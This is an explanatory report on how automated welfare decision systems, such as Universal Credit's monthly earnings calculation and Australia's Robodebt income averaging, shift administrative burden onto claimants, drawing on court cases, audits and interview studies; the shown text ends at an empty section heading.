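# Automated decision systems in welfare administration and the burden on claimants

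## What do these systems do, and what is administrative burden?

Welfare agencies decide who receives unemployment support, disability allowances, student grants or publicly funded care, and how much each person gets. Many now leave part of that work to automated decision systems, software that either makes a decision about a claim or produces a result that an official uses to decide. Some of these systems contain statistical models trained on past cases, but many contain only arithmetic and if/then rules that a clerk could apply by hand.

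Claimants are people who apply for, receive or used to receive a benefit or publicly funded care. To claim, they have to find out what support exists, fill in forms, find documents, wait, and put up with being judged. Researchers in public administration call the difficulties of dealing with the state "administrative burden". *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Interactions* (Halling and Baekgaard, 2024) dates the field's research agenda to 2012 and reviews 119 articles and working papers written since. Software can add to the burden or reduce it, and the same system often does both.

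### One claim, from application to appeal

A part-time shop worker in Edinburgh who rents a flat and has one child might apply for Universal Credit, the single benefit that the British government has been using to replace six older ones. The paper *Universal Credit* (Bennett, Currie and Podoletz, 2024) describes the process. She claims through a website or a central call centre. If the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry in charge, approves the claim, she gets an online account. She then deals with officials mostly through a written journal in that account, where she reports a new job or a change of address and uploads a doctor's note.

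Before approving a claim, an agency has to establish that the person is eligible. Officials can demand documents from the claimant or look up the facts themselves. In 2005, Congress made proof of citizenship a condition of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Wisconsin told its staff to get the proof from sources other than the claimant where they could, and it matched databases to find it (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, *Administrative Burden*, 2014).

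The software then calculates the payment. For the Edinburgh shop worker, it starts from a standard allowance that depends on her age and whether she has a partner. It adds amounts for rent and childcare and subtracts an amount for earnings. Her employer sends payroll data to the tax authority, so she does not report her wages herself. The ministry reads that data every day, and the software works out a new payment each month. The ministry wanted people to go "from application to receiving help without any manual intervention".

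Agencies keep checking claims for as long as they pay them. An agency may compare what a claimant has reported with what an employer or tax office holds, choose some claims for closer review, and require everyone to renew at intervals. Software can also spare people a check. From May 2011, staff in Wisconsin identified households that were very unlikely to lose eligibility and renewed them using state data, without requiring a form, so that officials could spend their time on riskier cases.

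If the agency concludes that it has paid too much, it recovers the money. Software can work out the debt, print the letter and take instalments from later payments. The claimant can dispute the decision, and in some systems nobody reads the file until that happens. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch student grants worked this way after 1986. Clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer produced and printed the decision, and an official assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

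### Five uses of software

Five different kinds of software can act on a claim like this one, and they go wrong in different ways.

A rule-based system uses facts about a household to calculate an amount of money. The rules come from legislation, and the same inputs always give the same output. Mistakes in the result come from a wrong input or from a rule that doesn't suit the person's circumstances.

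Data matching means comparing a claimant's records in two or more databases and acting on the differences. It too usually follows fixed rules. If two figures differ by more than a set threshold, the software opens a case, sends a letter or changes a payment. The danger is that the system's designers misinterpret a difference, since two databases may cover different periods or define income differently. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, used simple arithmetic to raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. The software divided a year's income from tax records into equal fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported for each fortnight.

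Risk scoring uses a model to rank claims by their estimated likelihood of containing fraud or error, so that the agency can choose which to check. Risk scoring is the task best suited to learned models. A programmer uses software to find which features of past claims went together with a bad outcome when investigated, then applies the pattern to new claims. An agency can also write a points table by hand. The score sets a claim's place in the queue for investigation and does not directly measure what the claimant is owed. A correct claim that lands near the top is a false positive, and the claimant has to prove that nothing is wrong.

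Needs classification uses a fixed formula to turn assessment answers into a level of care or funding. A nurse or assessor asks whether someone can dress, eat or get out of bed alone and enters the answers, and the formula assigns the person to a category with a set number of hours of help. Statisticians may have derived the formula's weights from data about earlier patients, but once in force, the formula doesn't change until someone rewrites it.

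Digital self-service covers the websites, accounts and apps through which people claim benefits and report changes. Apart from the occasional chatbot, it doesn't need machine learning, and it might not make any decisions about entitlement. But it determines who enters the data, which answers the form accepts and whether claimants can reach a person.

Bennett and colleagues describe the same range in the research literature, from plain eligibility calculations and data sharing between agencies to machine learning that detects fraud and scores individuals. Much of the documented harm came from simple rules, although public debate about algorithms in government tends to focus on machine learning. A fixed rule repeats the same error for everyone whose circumstances its designers left out, and it can do so for years while working exactly as written. A simple rule can be published, which helps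 somewhat, but a claimant who can read the rule may still be unable to see or correct the data that went into it.

### The three costs

Moynihan and colleagues set out the theory that most later work on administrative burden has used. They start from the citizen's experience, whereas older research on red tape looked mainly at how rules affect an organisation's own employees. That research counted rules as red tape only if they served no legitimate purpose, but a burden may serve one. Moynihan and colleagues divide burden into three costs.

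A learning cost is the effort of finding out what a benefit is, whether one qualifies and, where software is involved, how a decision was made. The Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid American workers through the tax system, is large and well known among policy specialists. Yet in surveys cited by Moynihan and colleagues, 43% of eligible people had never heard of it and 33% wrongly thought they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, by 41% among people who appeared eligible but had not claimed at first.

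A compliance cost is the time, money and paperwork needed to meet an agency's demands, including the demand to prove the agency wrong. For example, Wisconsin legislators worried that workers would take public health insurance when their employers offered a plan, so the state made applicants take a form to their employer to confirm that no affordable plan existed. Officials expected enrolment to fall by two or three per cent. Within a year it fell by 20% for children and 17.6% for parents. Very few low-income applicants had access to affordable insurance at work, so the form excluded almost no one who was ineligible. Eligible families did not notice the new rule, or were embarrassed to take the form to an employer who had little reason to fill it in. The state eventually took back the job of checking.

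A psychological cost is the stress, stigma, fear or loss of control that comes from dealing with an agency. Among Americans who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27% said they would not apply. Many disliked the thought of depending on government handouts, and many did not want others to see them paying with food stamps or to know they needed money. Where offices took applicants' fingerprints, fewer people completed the application.

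Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the three types of cost is uneven. It is strongest for compliance costs, where natural experiments show that new demands for income documents and face-to-face interviews reduce participation among eligible people. It is weakest for psychological costs. A field experiment tried to reduce the stigma of the tax credit by telling people that many of their peers claimed it or by presenting it as a reward for hard work, but this had no effect on take-up. That may only mean that a letter cannot change how people feel about a programme. At the time, hardly any experiments had tested treatments that might increase stigma, such as drug tests. Herd and Moynihan (2025) use the same three categories a decade later in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*.

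Small demands on claimants can have disproportionately large effects. Behavioural economists have found that people put off immediate trouble even when they lose a large future gain by doing so, stick with whatever happens by default, and fail to choose when they face too many options. Administrators who design a short form may overlook these effects. Such tendencies probably explain part of the gap in take-up between programmes, though the programmes also differ in many other ways. Social Security, the American public pension, reaches nearly everyone eligible. Estimates from the 2000s put take-up at around two-thirds for food stamps and between 42% and 52% for cash assistance to poor families. Means-tested programmes like the last two have to separate eligible from ineligible people, and they mostly do it by requiring claimants to prove their circumstances.

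### Burden as politics

Moynihan and colleagues also argue that the amount of burden, and how it is divided between the state and the individual, is often a deliberate political choice. Burdens suit politicians because hardly anyone notices them. Politicians have to defend a cut in benefit levels publicly, but a longer form or a shorter renewal period passes as a technical change or a measure against fraud.

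Their evidence is the history of Wisconsin's Medicaid programmes under three governors. Tommy Thompson, a Republican who wanted health insurance to help people leave welfare for work, shortened the application, placed officials with laptops in clinics and schools and, under federal pressure, dropped the test of applicants' savings. Jim Doyle, a Democrat who wanted to cover all children, added online applications and a single form for several programmes. Scott Walker, a Republican who thought the programme too big and open to fraud, appointed a commission that called for more frequent renewals and more face-to-face interviews. Most of the evidence of fraud by applicants was anecdotal, and the commission did not consider how its proposals would affect eligible people. The federal government blocked most of what Walker asked for.

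The pattern fits the theory well, but it comes from one programme in one state. The researchers infer intent from the match between what each governor said and what his officials then changed, with 24 interviews in support. The employer form fits the theory less well. It came in under Doyle, whose administration later worked hardest to remove barriers. It also cut enrolment by roughly six to ten times what officials had forecast, so although they intended some restriction, they do not seem to have intended that much.

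Moynihan and colleagues also argue that burdens fall unequally. Agencies are more likely to impose them on groups with little political power, and people with less money, less education or weaker command of the language find them harder to overcome. Poverty also uses up the attention that paperwork demands. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, go further and call burdens both a source and a consequence of inequality. Herd and Moynihan (2023), in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality*, argue that the total burden in the United States fell while inequality in burdens grew, and they blame wider state control over targeted programmes, the delivery of benefits through the tax system, and reliance on private providers.

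Nearly all of this evidence is American, which is a limitation because the subject's main cases come from several continents. *Experiences of administrative burden in context* (2025) starts from a similar problem, noting in its abstract that the evidence comes mostly from Western countries and from social policy. Its researchers surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, Mexico, South Korea and Denmark, and those in the United States and Mexico reported spending considerably more time on dealings with government.

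### Triggers, overlaps and intent

Applying the three costs to software requires distinguishing them from the events that cause them. A delay, for example, may take up one person's afternoon, keep another awake at night and leave a third unable to pay the rent. Holler and Tarshish, in *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Encounters*, call such events triggers. They found three in interviews with twenty Israelis who had claimed disability or income support: waiting, breakdowns in communication, and administrative errors. One woman waited two years for back payments because a single document was missing and nobody had told her. Another received less than she was due, or nothing, in months when the agency believed she earned 20,000 shekels, and she had to go to the office each time to correct the error.

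The distinction is useful because the same trigger can be nearly harmless or very burdensome. One interviewee, who could not take buses and needed a whole day to get to the agency's branch, found it far easier to wait at home. Many were frustrated and angry at having to wait, especially when they had no reliable information about why or how long. An error also tends to burden claimants twice, once when it cuts their payment and again when they try to get it corrected. All twenty interviewees had eventually claimed successfully, so the study does not cover people who gave up, who may well be the people the triggers burdened most.

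Bækgaard and Tankink (2022) complain that researchers sometimes use "burden" for what the state does and sometimes for what people experience, and so lose sight of how one leads to the other. They have also pointed out, as Bennett and colleagues report, that the three costs can be impossible to separate. A claimant working out how to comply with a rule is learning and complying at once, and may also be frightened. Bennett and colleagues prefer to sort the costs of Universal Credit by what the claimant loses, into temporal, financial and emotional costs. The original three are still useful as a list of things to look for, but they work badly as categories for sorting each hour of a claimant's trouble.

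Burdens can also arise without anyone intending them. *The Political Economy of Administrative Burdens* (Peeters, 2020) classifies burdens by whether they were intended and whether they come from formal procedure or informal habits. Walker's proposed checks were formal and intended. The employer form was a formal burden whose full effect was unintended. An office that keeps losing people's documents imposes an informal burden that probably nobody chose, although some of the Israeli claimants had come to suspect it was deliberate. Unintended burdens matter for automated systems, where it is often hard to show that anyone meant to make life difficult for claimants. These burdens are just as hard on claimants as intended ones, and they may last longer because there is no policy to defend or reverse.

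### Who does the work

Either the claimant or the state can do the work of establishing a claim. In their book *Administrative Burden*, Herd and Moynihan distinguish two ways the state can relieve citizens of this work. It can drop a requirement, for example by taking people's word that they are citizens, or it can keep the requirement and have officials check a database instead.

Social Security is the classic case of the second. Its rules are strict and it needs a lifetime of earnings records, but the government collects those records as people work, so a pensioner does not have to produce forty years of payslips. Moynihan and colleagues put its error rate near zero, which is evidence that a programme can be accurate without making claimants prove things. Automatic enrolment goes furthest, because the agency finds eligible people in data it already holds and signs them up. They need not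 hear of the programme, apply for it or ask for help. Wisconsin did this once under Governor Doyle and reached a very large number of eligible people who had not enrolled. Herd, Harvey and colleagues (2013) studied changes of this kind in Medicaid.

Automation can also shift work from the agency to claimants. In the 1990s the Dutch student finance agency began to do without the clerks who had typed in paper forms, because students were entering the data themselves. The agency was also linking its computers to those of the tax authority and the municipalities, so students no longer had to supply some facts. Because one reorganisation can move work in both directions, finding out whether a system lightens the burden on claimants means following each task separately.

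### From the counter to the design office

The history of that Dutch agency is also the best-known account of how computers change who holds power over a claim. Bovens and Zouridis begin with what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal with citizens in person and have real discretion over what those citizens receive. Before computers, the officials who awarded student grants had a great deal of discretion. They knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for university.

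Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the step before it. A printed template for decisions needs fixed categories of decision, which need a standard assessment, which in turn needs standard data. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, no one normally handles individual cases. The remaining staff build and maintain the systems, manage the process, or answer the public's questions and objections.

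They do not regret the loss of the old office, since software does not apply an official's personal opinion about who can sew. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported the officials. They limit their claim to large "decision-making factories", agencies that apply detailed if/then law to thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

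Their main point is that discretion did not disappear but moved to system designers, legal staff and IT specialists. They decide how to translate a statute's vague terms into code, which definition of income to use and which databases to link. In doing so they make policy, much as the officials at the counter once did. The Dutch designers built one reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into the grant system, and an administrative court rejected it. Until a court intervenes, such a reading applies to every student. Automated decisions can also be too rigid, because they leave out facts that matter to a person's case if the designers provided no field for them.

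Moynihan and colleagues treated technology mostly as a way to reduce burdens, through online applications and shared data. In their account, the preferences of elected officials, stakeholders, political appointees, managers and street-level bureaucrats shaped burdens, but they did not list system designers. Bennett and colleagues, who interviewed 44 Universal Credit claimants in Scotland, argue that a system's technical features can themselves be an important origin of burden. They recruited many of the claimants through food banks and community centres, so the interviews show how such burdens arise but not how common they are. Schwoerer (2025), in *The UX of bureaucracy*, similarly argues that poor design of interface elements such as screens and menus often creates new burdens, though she offers a framework and no measurements.

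The addition seems right, as an example from Wisconsin shows. Under Thompson, the state told its eligibility workers to make assumptions when necessary to complete a form, and to look for missing evidence themselves before turning anyone away. An official can follow such an instruction immediately. In a fully automated system, someone has to have foreseen the gap and written the assumption into the code, and that person will probably never meet the claimant who needs it. In the Dutch system, an official looked at the file only after a complaint or an objection, so it had become the student's job to spot the error and to know enough about the decision to say what was wrong with it.

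## What does automatic calculation ask claimants to understand?

A person who works and claims Universal Credit gets a new calculation every month, usually without any official looking at it. The arithmetic is simple, but to predict the result she has to know when her monthly assessment period starts and ends, when her employer will pay her and what the employer has told the tax authority. She has to know more than this to tell whether the result is wrong.

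### The monthly calculation

The standard allowance and any additions, such as those for rent or children, make up a claimant's maximum amount. In the government's *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027*, the standard allowance for a single person aged 25 or over is £424.90 a month. From the maximum the software subtracts 55p for every pound of earnings, a rate known as the taper. People who have children, or a health condition that limits their ability to work, can first earn a certain sum without any deduction. This sum is the work allowance, and in 2026–27 it is £427 a month for those who get help with rent and £710 for those who don't. For someone with no other income:

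award = maximum amount − 55% × (earnings − work allowance)

The software deducts nothing if earnings are below the work allowance, and the award can't fall below zero. The models that the ministry uses to pick claims for checks don't affect this calculation.

Each claimant has her own "month", called an assessment period. It starts on the same day of the month as her entitlement did, normally the day she claimed. Someone who applied on 25 March has assessment periods that run from the 25th of each month to the 24th of the next. The ministry pays within seven days of the end of each period, so each payment reflects the period that has just ended.

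The ministry reads payroll data each day from a feed called Real Time Information, and its software adds up the earnings reported during the assessment period. If no report arrives, it normally treats earnings as nil. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), the system can therefore adjust an award each month without an official making a separate decision about earnings. Bennett and colleagues point out that the software considers how much someone received and when, but not how long she worked to earn it. Claimants see the result on a statement in their online account about five or six days before the money reaches their bank.

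### Two paydays in one month

Suppose a claimant has a maximum award of £1,000 and no work allowance, and her employer pays her £1,000 every four weeks. In an ordinary monthly assessment period, the software deducts 55% of her earnings, which is £550, and awards her £450. But she has thirteen paydays a year and only twelve assessment periods, so once a year two paydays fall in the same period. The software then counts £2,000 of earnings, and the deduction rises to £1,100. This is more than her maximum award, so she gets nothing for that period.

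Over the year, this leaves her £100 better off. Her eleven awards of £450 come to £4,950. If the software had spread her £13,000 of wages evenly over twelve months, it would have awarded her about £404 a month, or £4,850 in all. She gains because the software could deduct only £1,000 in the month with two paydays.

The harm comes from the swing in her monthly income. The ministry pays in arrears, so in the month when two wages arrive she still receives the previous period's £450 and has £2,450 to live on. The following month she has only her £1,000 wage, instead of the usual £1,450. To cover the shortfall, she needs to have saved £450 of the second wage, part of it for rent, because the missing award includes her help with rent. If she hasn't worked this out from a calendar, she finds out from her statement less than a week before payday.

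The official guidance *Universal Credit and earnings*, last updated in May 2024, warns claimants that some assessment periods will include an extra payday. Each year, claimants paid every four weeks should expect one period with two paydays, those paid fortnightly should expect two periods with three paydays, and those paid weekly should expect four periods with five paydays.

Couples have more to keep track of because they claim jointly and the software combines their earnings before it applies the taper. If one partner is paid every four weeks and the other every week, as many as five months of the year can contain an extra payday. According to the housing charity Shelter's *Universal credit and working*, the statement shows a couple's take-home pay as a single figure, with each person's earnings underneath. Drawing on research with couples, Griffiths (2021) tentatively concluded in *Universal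 Credit and Automated Decision Making* that automated assessment and payment may be adding to the burden on some claimants. Griffiths also warned that rigid parameters in the software might limit how far governments could later reform the benefit. The ministry had already made a similar point in court, when four claimants sought a change to how the calculation treated their wages.

### The Johnson case

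Danielle Johnson worked as a dinner lady at a school, which paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. She had claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started the job, so her assessment periods began on the last day of the month. Whenever that day fell on a weekend or a bank holiday, the school paid her early. Her wage then counted towards the assessment period that was just ending, which already contained the previous month's wage. The new period contained no wage.

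Unlike the four-weekly worker with no work allowance, Johnson lost money permanently. She qualified for a work allowance because she had a daughter. The software applies the allowance once in each assessment period, and she could not carry it over from a period with no wages. In 2018 the allowance for claimants who got help with rent was £192 and the taper was 63%, so each lost allowance cost about £121. Someone with Johnson's dates had four assessment periods without a wage that year and would have lost £484, close to the £500 a year that Johnson said she was losing. At 2026–27 rates, a lost allowance would cost about £235.

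The swings were also large. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) gives figures for all four women. Johnson's award was over £900 after a period with no wage payments, about £750 after a period with one payment and about £480 after a period with two. Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, received £64 in one month and well over £1,000 in four others. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent, borrowed from her parents, brother and friends, and told the court that she had twice attempted suicide.

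None of them could reasonably have predicted this. Staff at the Jobcentre, the local benefits office, had not told them that the date of a claim could affect how much they received. Woods's sister, whose assessment periods began on the 15th, never had the problem. The dates were almost impossible to change once a claim was in. When Woods closed her claim and opened a new one, she got the same dates, because a claimant had to stay off the benefit for more than six months to get new ones. Barrett and another of the women, Katie Stewart, asked their employers for a different payday and were refused. Woods turned down a promotion and put off a career in the National Health Service, which pays on the last working day of the month. She took secretarial work at a livestock auction instead, because its owners agreed to pay her in the first week.

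The ministry accepted that the effect was arbitrary. It argued that a system serving millions of people needs simple inputs and clear rules, and that any exception would be expensive. One of its witnesses said an automated fix would cost at least £7.35 million, and another said many hundreds of millions. Correcting a single case by hand would take an official about an hour and a half.

A lower court had ruled for the women in 2019 by reading the regulations flexibly, so that earnings could be matched to the period in which someone had earned them. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading. Lady Justice Rose reasoned that Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation, and that a computer cannot judge which month a commission or a builder's lump sum belongs to. But the court still found for the women, because no reasonable minister would have refused to fix this particular problem.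 Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, and Rose did not accept that programmers were unable to make the software recognise a salary paid a day early. The ministry had amended the regulations many times for other purposes without, as she put it, "fatally upsetting the computer". *Fatally upsetting the computer*, a legal commentary by Meers, presents the case as a conflict between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives.

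I think the court drew the right distinction, though it left many people out. *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), in force since that November, apply to people with regular monthly pay who receive two payments in one assessment period. The Department for Work and Pensions may now treat one of those payments as belonging to another period. According to the official guidance, this "usually" happens automatically, and claimants should send a message through their account if the amount looks wrong, so they still need to check it. It is unclear how many people the change helped. The court had heard that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants, while the department put it at less than 1% of those in work.

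The new rule did not help people paid every four weeks, and the same argument later failed in court for them. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity, supported a home carer called Pantellerisco who worked 16 hours a week at the national living wage. Those hours should have exempted her from the benefit cap, a ceiling on a household's total benefits. But the exemption depended on earning £569.23 in an assessment period, and four weeks' wages came to £525.44, so the ministry capped her benefit in eleven periods out of twelve. According to CPAG's *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly*, she won in the High Court in 2020 but lost in the Court of Appeal in 2021, where the judges held that adjusting the calculation for her would mean giving up the principle of counting actual receipts. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2022.

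### When the payroll record is wrong

Bennett and colleagues interviewed 44 claimants in 2022 and 2023, after the rule had changed. Thirty-eight lived in Edinburgh, 20 had disabilities, and 25 stayed in touch with the researchers for six to twelve months. Charities helped to find the participants, who therefore probably had more money trouble than most claimants. The study had no comparison group on the older benefits.

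Most working claimants said they didn't understand how their payment was calculated. Some taught themselves using Facebook groups or calculators on independent websites. One claimant, whom the researchers call Alex, was losing £14.12 a month to a deduction listed under debts and loan repayments. Alex asked at the Jobcentre but still could not find out what it was for.

Fiona was paid every four weeks, so she sometimes had two paydays in one month. She did not know when this would happen, or that she would have to cover her own rent when it did. When she telephoned, staff told her to look at her online journal, which she couldn't follow. She borrowed money, went to food banks and ended up owing her landlord £600.

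Mistakes in the earnings feed caused a different kind of problem. Tess's employer failed to report her wages one month and reported double the next. The correction was good enough for tax purposes, but her Universal Credit payment fell to £100 and she had to apply for a crisis grant. She rang her company, the ministry and the tax authority, but never got the payment recalculated. It was the third time an employer's mistake had cut her payment. Amy's statement showed no earnings for a month in which she had worked, and the ministry overpaid her. She noticed and put the extra money aside in case she had to give it back.

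Amy offered her payslips as proof, but officials would not consider them and told her to wait for the tax authority to update its data. Disputes like these took about two months, and some claimants borrowed or used food banks in the meantime. Claimants have to chase both the employer that holds the record and the ministry that relies on it, because they cannot change the record themselves.

The law does not seem to require this. Under the 2020 regulations, when a reported payment appears to be wrong, the ministry must work out the earnings itself from whatever evidence it thinks fit, which could surely include a payslip. A claimant who disputes the tax authority's figures also has a right to ask for a formal decision, which she can challenge. But when people report a mistake without asking for a formal decision, staff start an internal dispute, which has no basis in legislation and no deadline.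 A claimant therefore needs to know about the formal decision to get the stronger procedure.

Pete, however, preferred the system to tax credits, an older benefit he had previously claimed. Tax credits required people to estimate their income for the year ahead, and those who earned more than they estimated could end the year in debt. Pete liked that the new payment adjusts each month to his actual circumstances, which is a strong point in its favour for anyone whose wages drop suddenly. The monthly feed removed the need to estimate and report income. It left the work of checking, which falls mainly on people whose pay is irregular or whose employers make mistakes.

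### Statements that change afterwards

Claimants need a record of their awards to check them. *You reap what you code* reports Mears's research for CPAG, which included interviews with 28 claimants and 13 welfare advisers and about fifty freedom of information requests. She found that when the ministry changed an award, the new payment statement replaced the old one in the claimant's account, and nothing on the page showed that anyone had edited it. One claimant's statement made it look as though the ministry had paid the right amount on the right day, but the claimant's bank statement proved that it hadn't.

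This makes an error harder to deal with even after someone has corrected it. A claimant who wants to know what changed needs both versions, but unless she saved the first, she can only compare the new statement with her bank balance. It also weakens any later complaint, because the official record now supports the ministry's account. Storing both versions would cost little, and Mears lists it among several cheap improvements.

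The statements also left out anything the software had not identified as applying to the claimant. Mears's example is carer's allowance, a separate benefit for people who look after someone disabled. If a claimant started receiving it after her Universal Credit claim began, the software automatically deducted it as income but did not automatically add the extra amount that Universal Credit includes for carers (£209.34 a month in 2026–27). She had to tell the ministry that she was a carer, although it was already deducting her carer's allowance. Another woman had to contact officials every month for five months because the calculation kept including a jobseeker's benefit she no longer received.

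CPAG campaigns on behalf of claimants and collects cases from advisers who see things go wrong, so its research can't show how often this happens. But the carer example matters more than a single anecdote because it describes how the software treated everyone in that position.

### Is lost money a burden?

Bennett and colleagues treat financial costs as a separate category, arguing that the three standard costs leave out the money claimants lose. Fiona's case supports their argument. The hours she spent on the telephone were learning and compliance costs, and her worry was a psychological cost, but her £600 of arrears fits none of these categories. Compliance costs include money spent meeting an agency's demands, such as a bus fare, but not debt or missing income.

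A 2009 Institute for Fiscal Studies report on the older British benefits had already divided the burden on claimants into time, money and psychological effects. The later paper adds the income people lose and the debts they run up because a system is confusing or wrong.

If every loss of benefit counts as an administrative burden, so does a cut in the standard allowance, and the term no longer has a specific meaning. Researchers also use burdens to explain why eligible people go without money, and that explanation becomes circular if going without is part of the burden.

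One test of whether a loss counts as burden is whether the claimant would still have suffered it if she had understood the system perfectly and officials had corrected every mistake at once. Fiona would have kept back enough for the rent, and Tess would have received the right payment, so their losses count. Johnson's loss of £500 a year is harder to classify. Once she had claimed, no amount of understanding could have prevented it, which makes it look like a fault in the rules. But she would have kept her work allowance if she had known to claim in the middle of the month.

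## What happens when mismatched records become a debt?

Universal Credit claimants have to check each month's payment, but data matching can make people defend payments from years ago if the agency's records disagree with those of an employer, a tax office or an airline. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and Britain misread such differences on a large scale, and thousands of people who owed nothing had to prove it.

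### Why agencies match records

Benefit agencies have good reason to check other databases. People's circumstances change after an agency has approved a claim, and many forget to report the change or don't know that they should. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent may claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so an error can continue for years. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC put the cost of fraud and error at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of its spending on the benefit. Parents who had moved abroad and kept claiming were one of the main causes. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) gives an estimate of £55 billion to £81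 billion a year for the British government as a whole, mostly in tax and welfare.

Instead of matching records, an agency could ask every claimant to reconfirm the facts at intervals, but that would create work for millions of people whose claims are correct. HMRC used this argument to defend matching. The argument is fair if matching mostly flags people whose claims are wrong and anyone flagged by mistake can easily show that their claim is correct.

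### A year's income in equal fortnights

Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015 and ended in November 2019. The Department of Human Services ran it through Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits. The government adopted it as a budget measure to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 tax year.

Centrelink set benefits by the fortnight, while the tax office recorded each person's yearly earnings. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, staff guidance from Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, describes how the agency treated unexplained differences between their records. The agency averaged the tax figure over the year's 26 fortnights and charged the person for any benefit she would not have received on those earnings.

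Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on unemployment benefit. She truthfully reports no earnings in any of them. Averaging gives:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

She now appears to have failed to report A$1,000 of earnings in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. The real income test had several bands, but suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so her debt comes to 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, even though she was entitled to all of that money.

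The same arithmetic can undercharge someone who did hide earnings. Suppose a man earns A$1,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit, declares none of it, and has no other income that year. He owes A$5,850. But his tax record shows A$13,000, which averages to A$500 a fortnight over the full year, so the software would calculate a debt of only A$2,600. If neither he nor the honest claimant answers the agency's letter, the honest claimant's bill is more than twice as large as his.

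Deanna Amato's case resembled that of the woman in the example. Amato had worked full-time for half the financial year and then claimed Austudy, a student payment, when she began a course. Her 2019 test case in the Federal Court led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

Few claimants had the steady income that averaging assumes. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, the unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year. More than 80% of people with variable incomes at times earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average. Many had also spent only part of the year on benefit. Australian governments had encouraged irregular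 work by changing social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to let people keep more of their benefit when they took casual jobs.

An early official review was more favourable to the system. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) examined the online version as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about the federal government. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports his view that the data matching worked well and that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules on calculating income.

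The two findings can be reconciled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) distinguishes the calculation, which had not changed, from the information used in it. The software could work out a correct debt from fortnightly earnings, but it had those figures only if the claimant supplied them.

### Letters, payslips and debt collectors

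Before automation, a Centrelink officer made basic enquiries before deciding whether to write to someone. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme* puts the number of such interventions at about 20,000 a year. By 2017, the automated system was sending 20,000 notices a week, with a reported error rate of 20%, according to *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017). That rate can include only the errors that were discovered.

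The letter imposed the first learning cost. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department's letters did not explain why or how it had raised a debt, and for certain periods they gave no telephone number. They sent people to a website to check what the tax office had recorded. The woman in the example would have found the correct figure, A$26,000, there. To see the mistake, she would have had to know that the software would divide it by 26.

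Those who did work it out then had to find the evidence, which was mainly a compliance cost. Centrelink wanted payslips or bank statements, dating back to 2010 for the earliest debts, and refused to review some debts without them. In 2016, Parliament had also repealed the six-year limit on recovering such debts, so former claimants could no longer assume it was safe to throw away old payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended bringing the limit back. People who sought help at an office or by telephone often couldn't get the problem resolved. The department hired short-term staff to handle the enquiries, but they lacked the necessary knowledge.

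Claimants also bore a psychological burden of fear and shame. A student in his early twenties told The Canberra Times that he had spent hours on the phone to Centrelink and expected to have to defend himself in court. The department also used private debt collectors, and Bushell-Embling reports accusations that it passed cases to them before people had a chance to dispute the debt. RNZ (2023) describes people who took out loans, sold their cars or used up their savings to pay within weeks. It quotes Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Some people went without food, and some died by suicide.

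These burdens made one another worse. Someone who did not understand the letter was less likely to know which payslips mattered, and someone frightened of a collector might pay without looking for them. Paying ended the demands, but it also left the agency with no reason to think the debt was wrong.

### Moving the burden of proof

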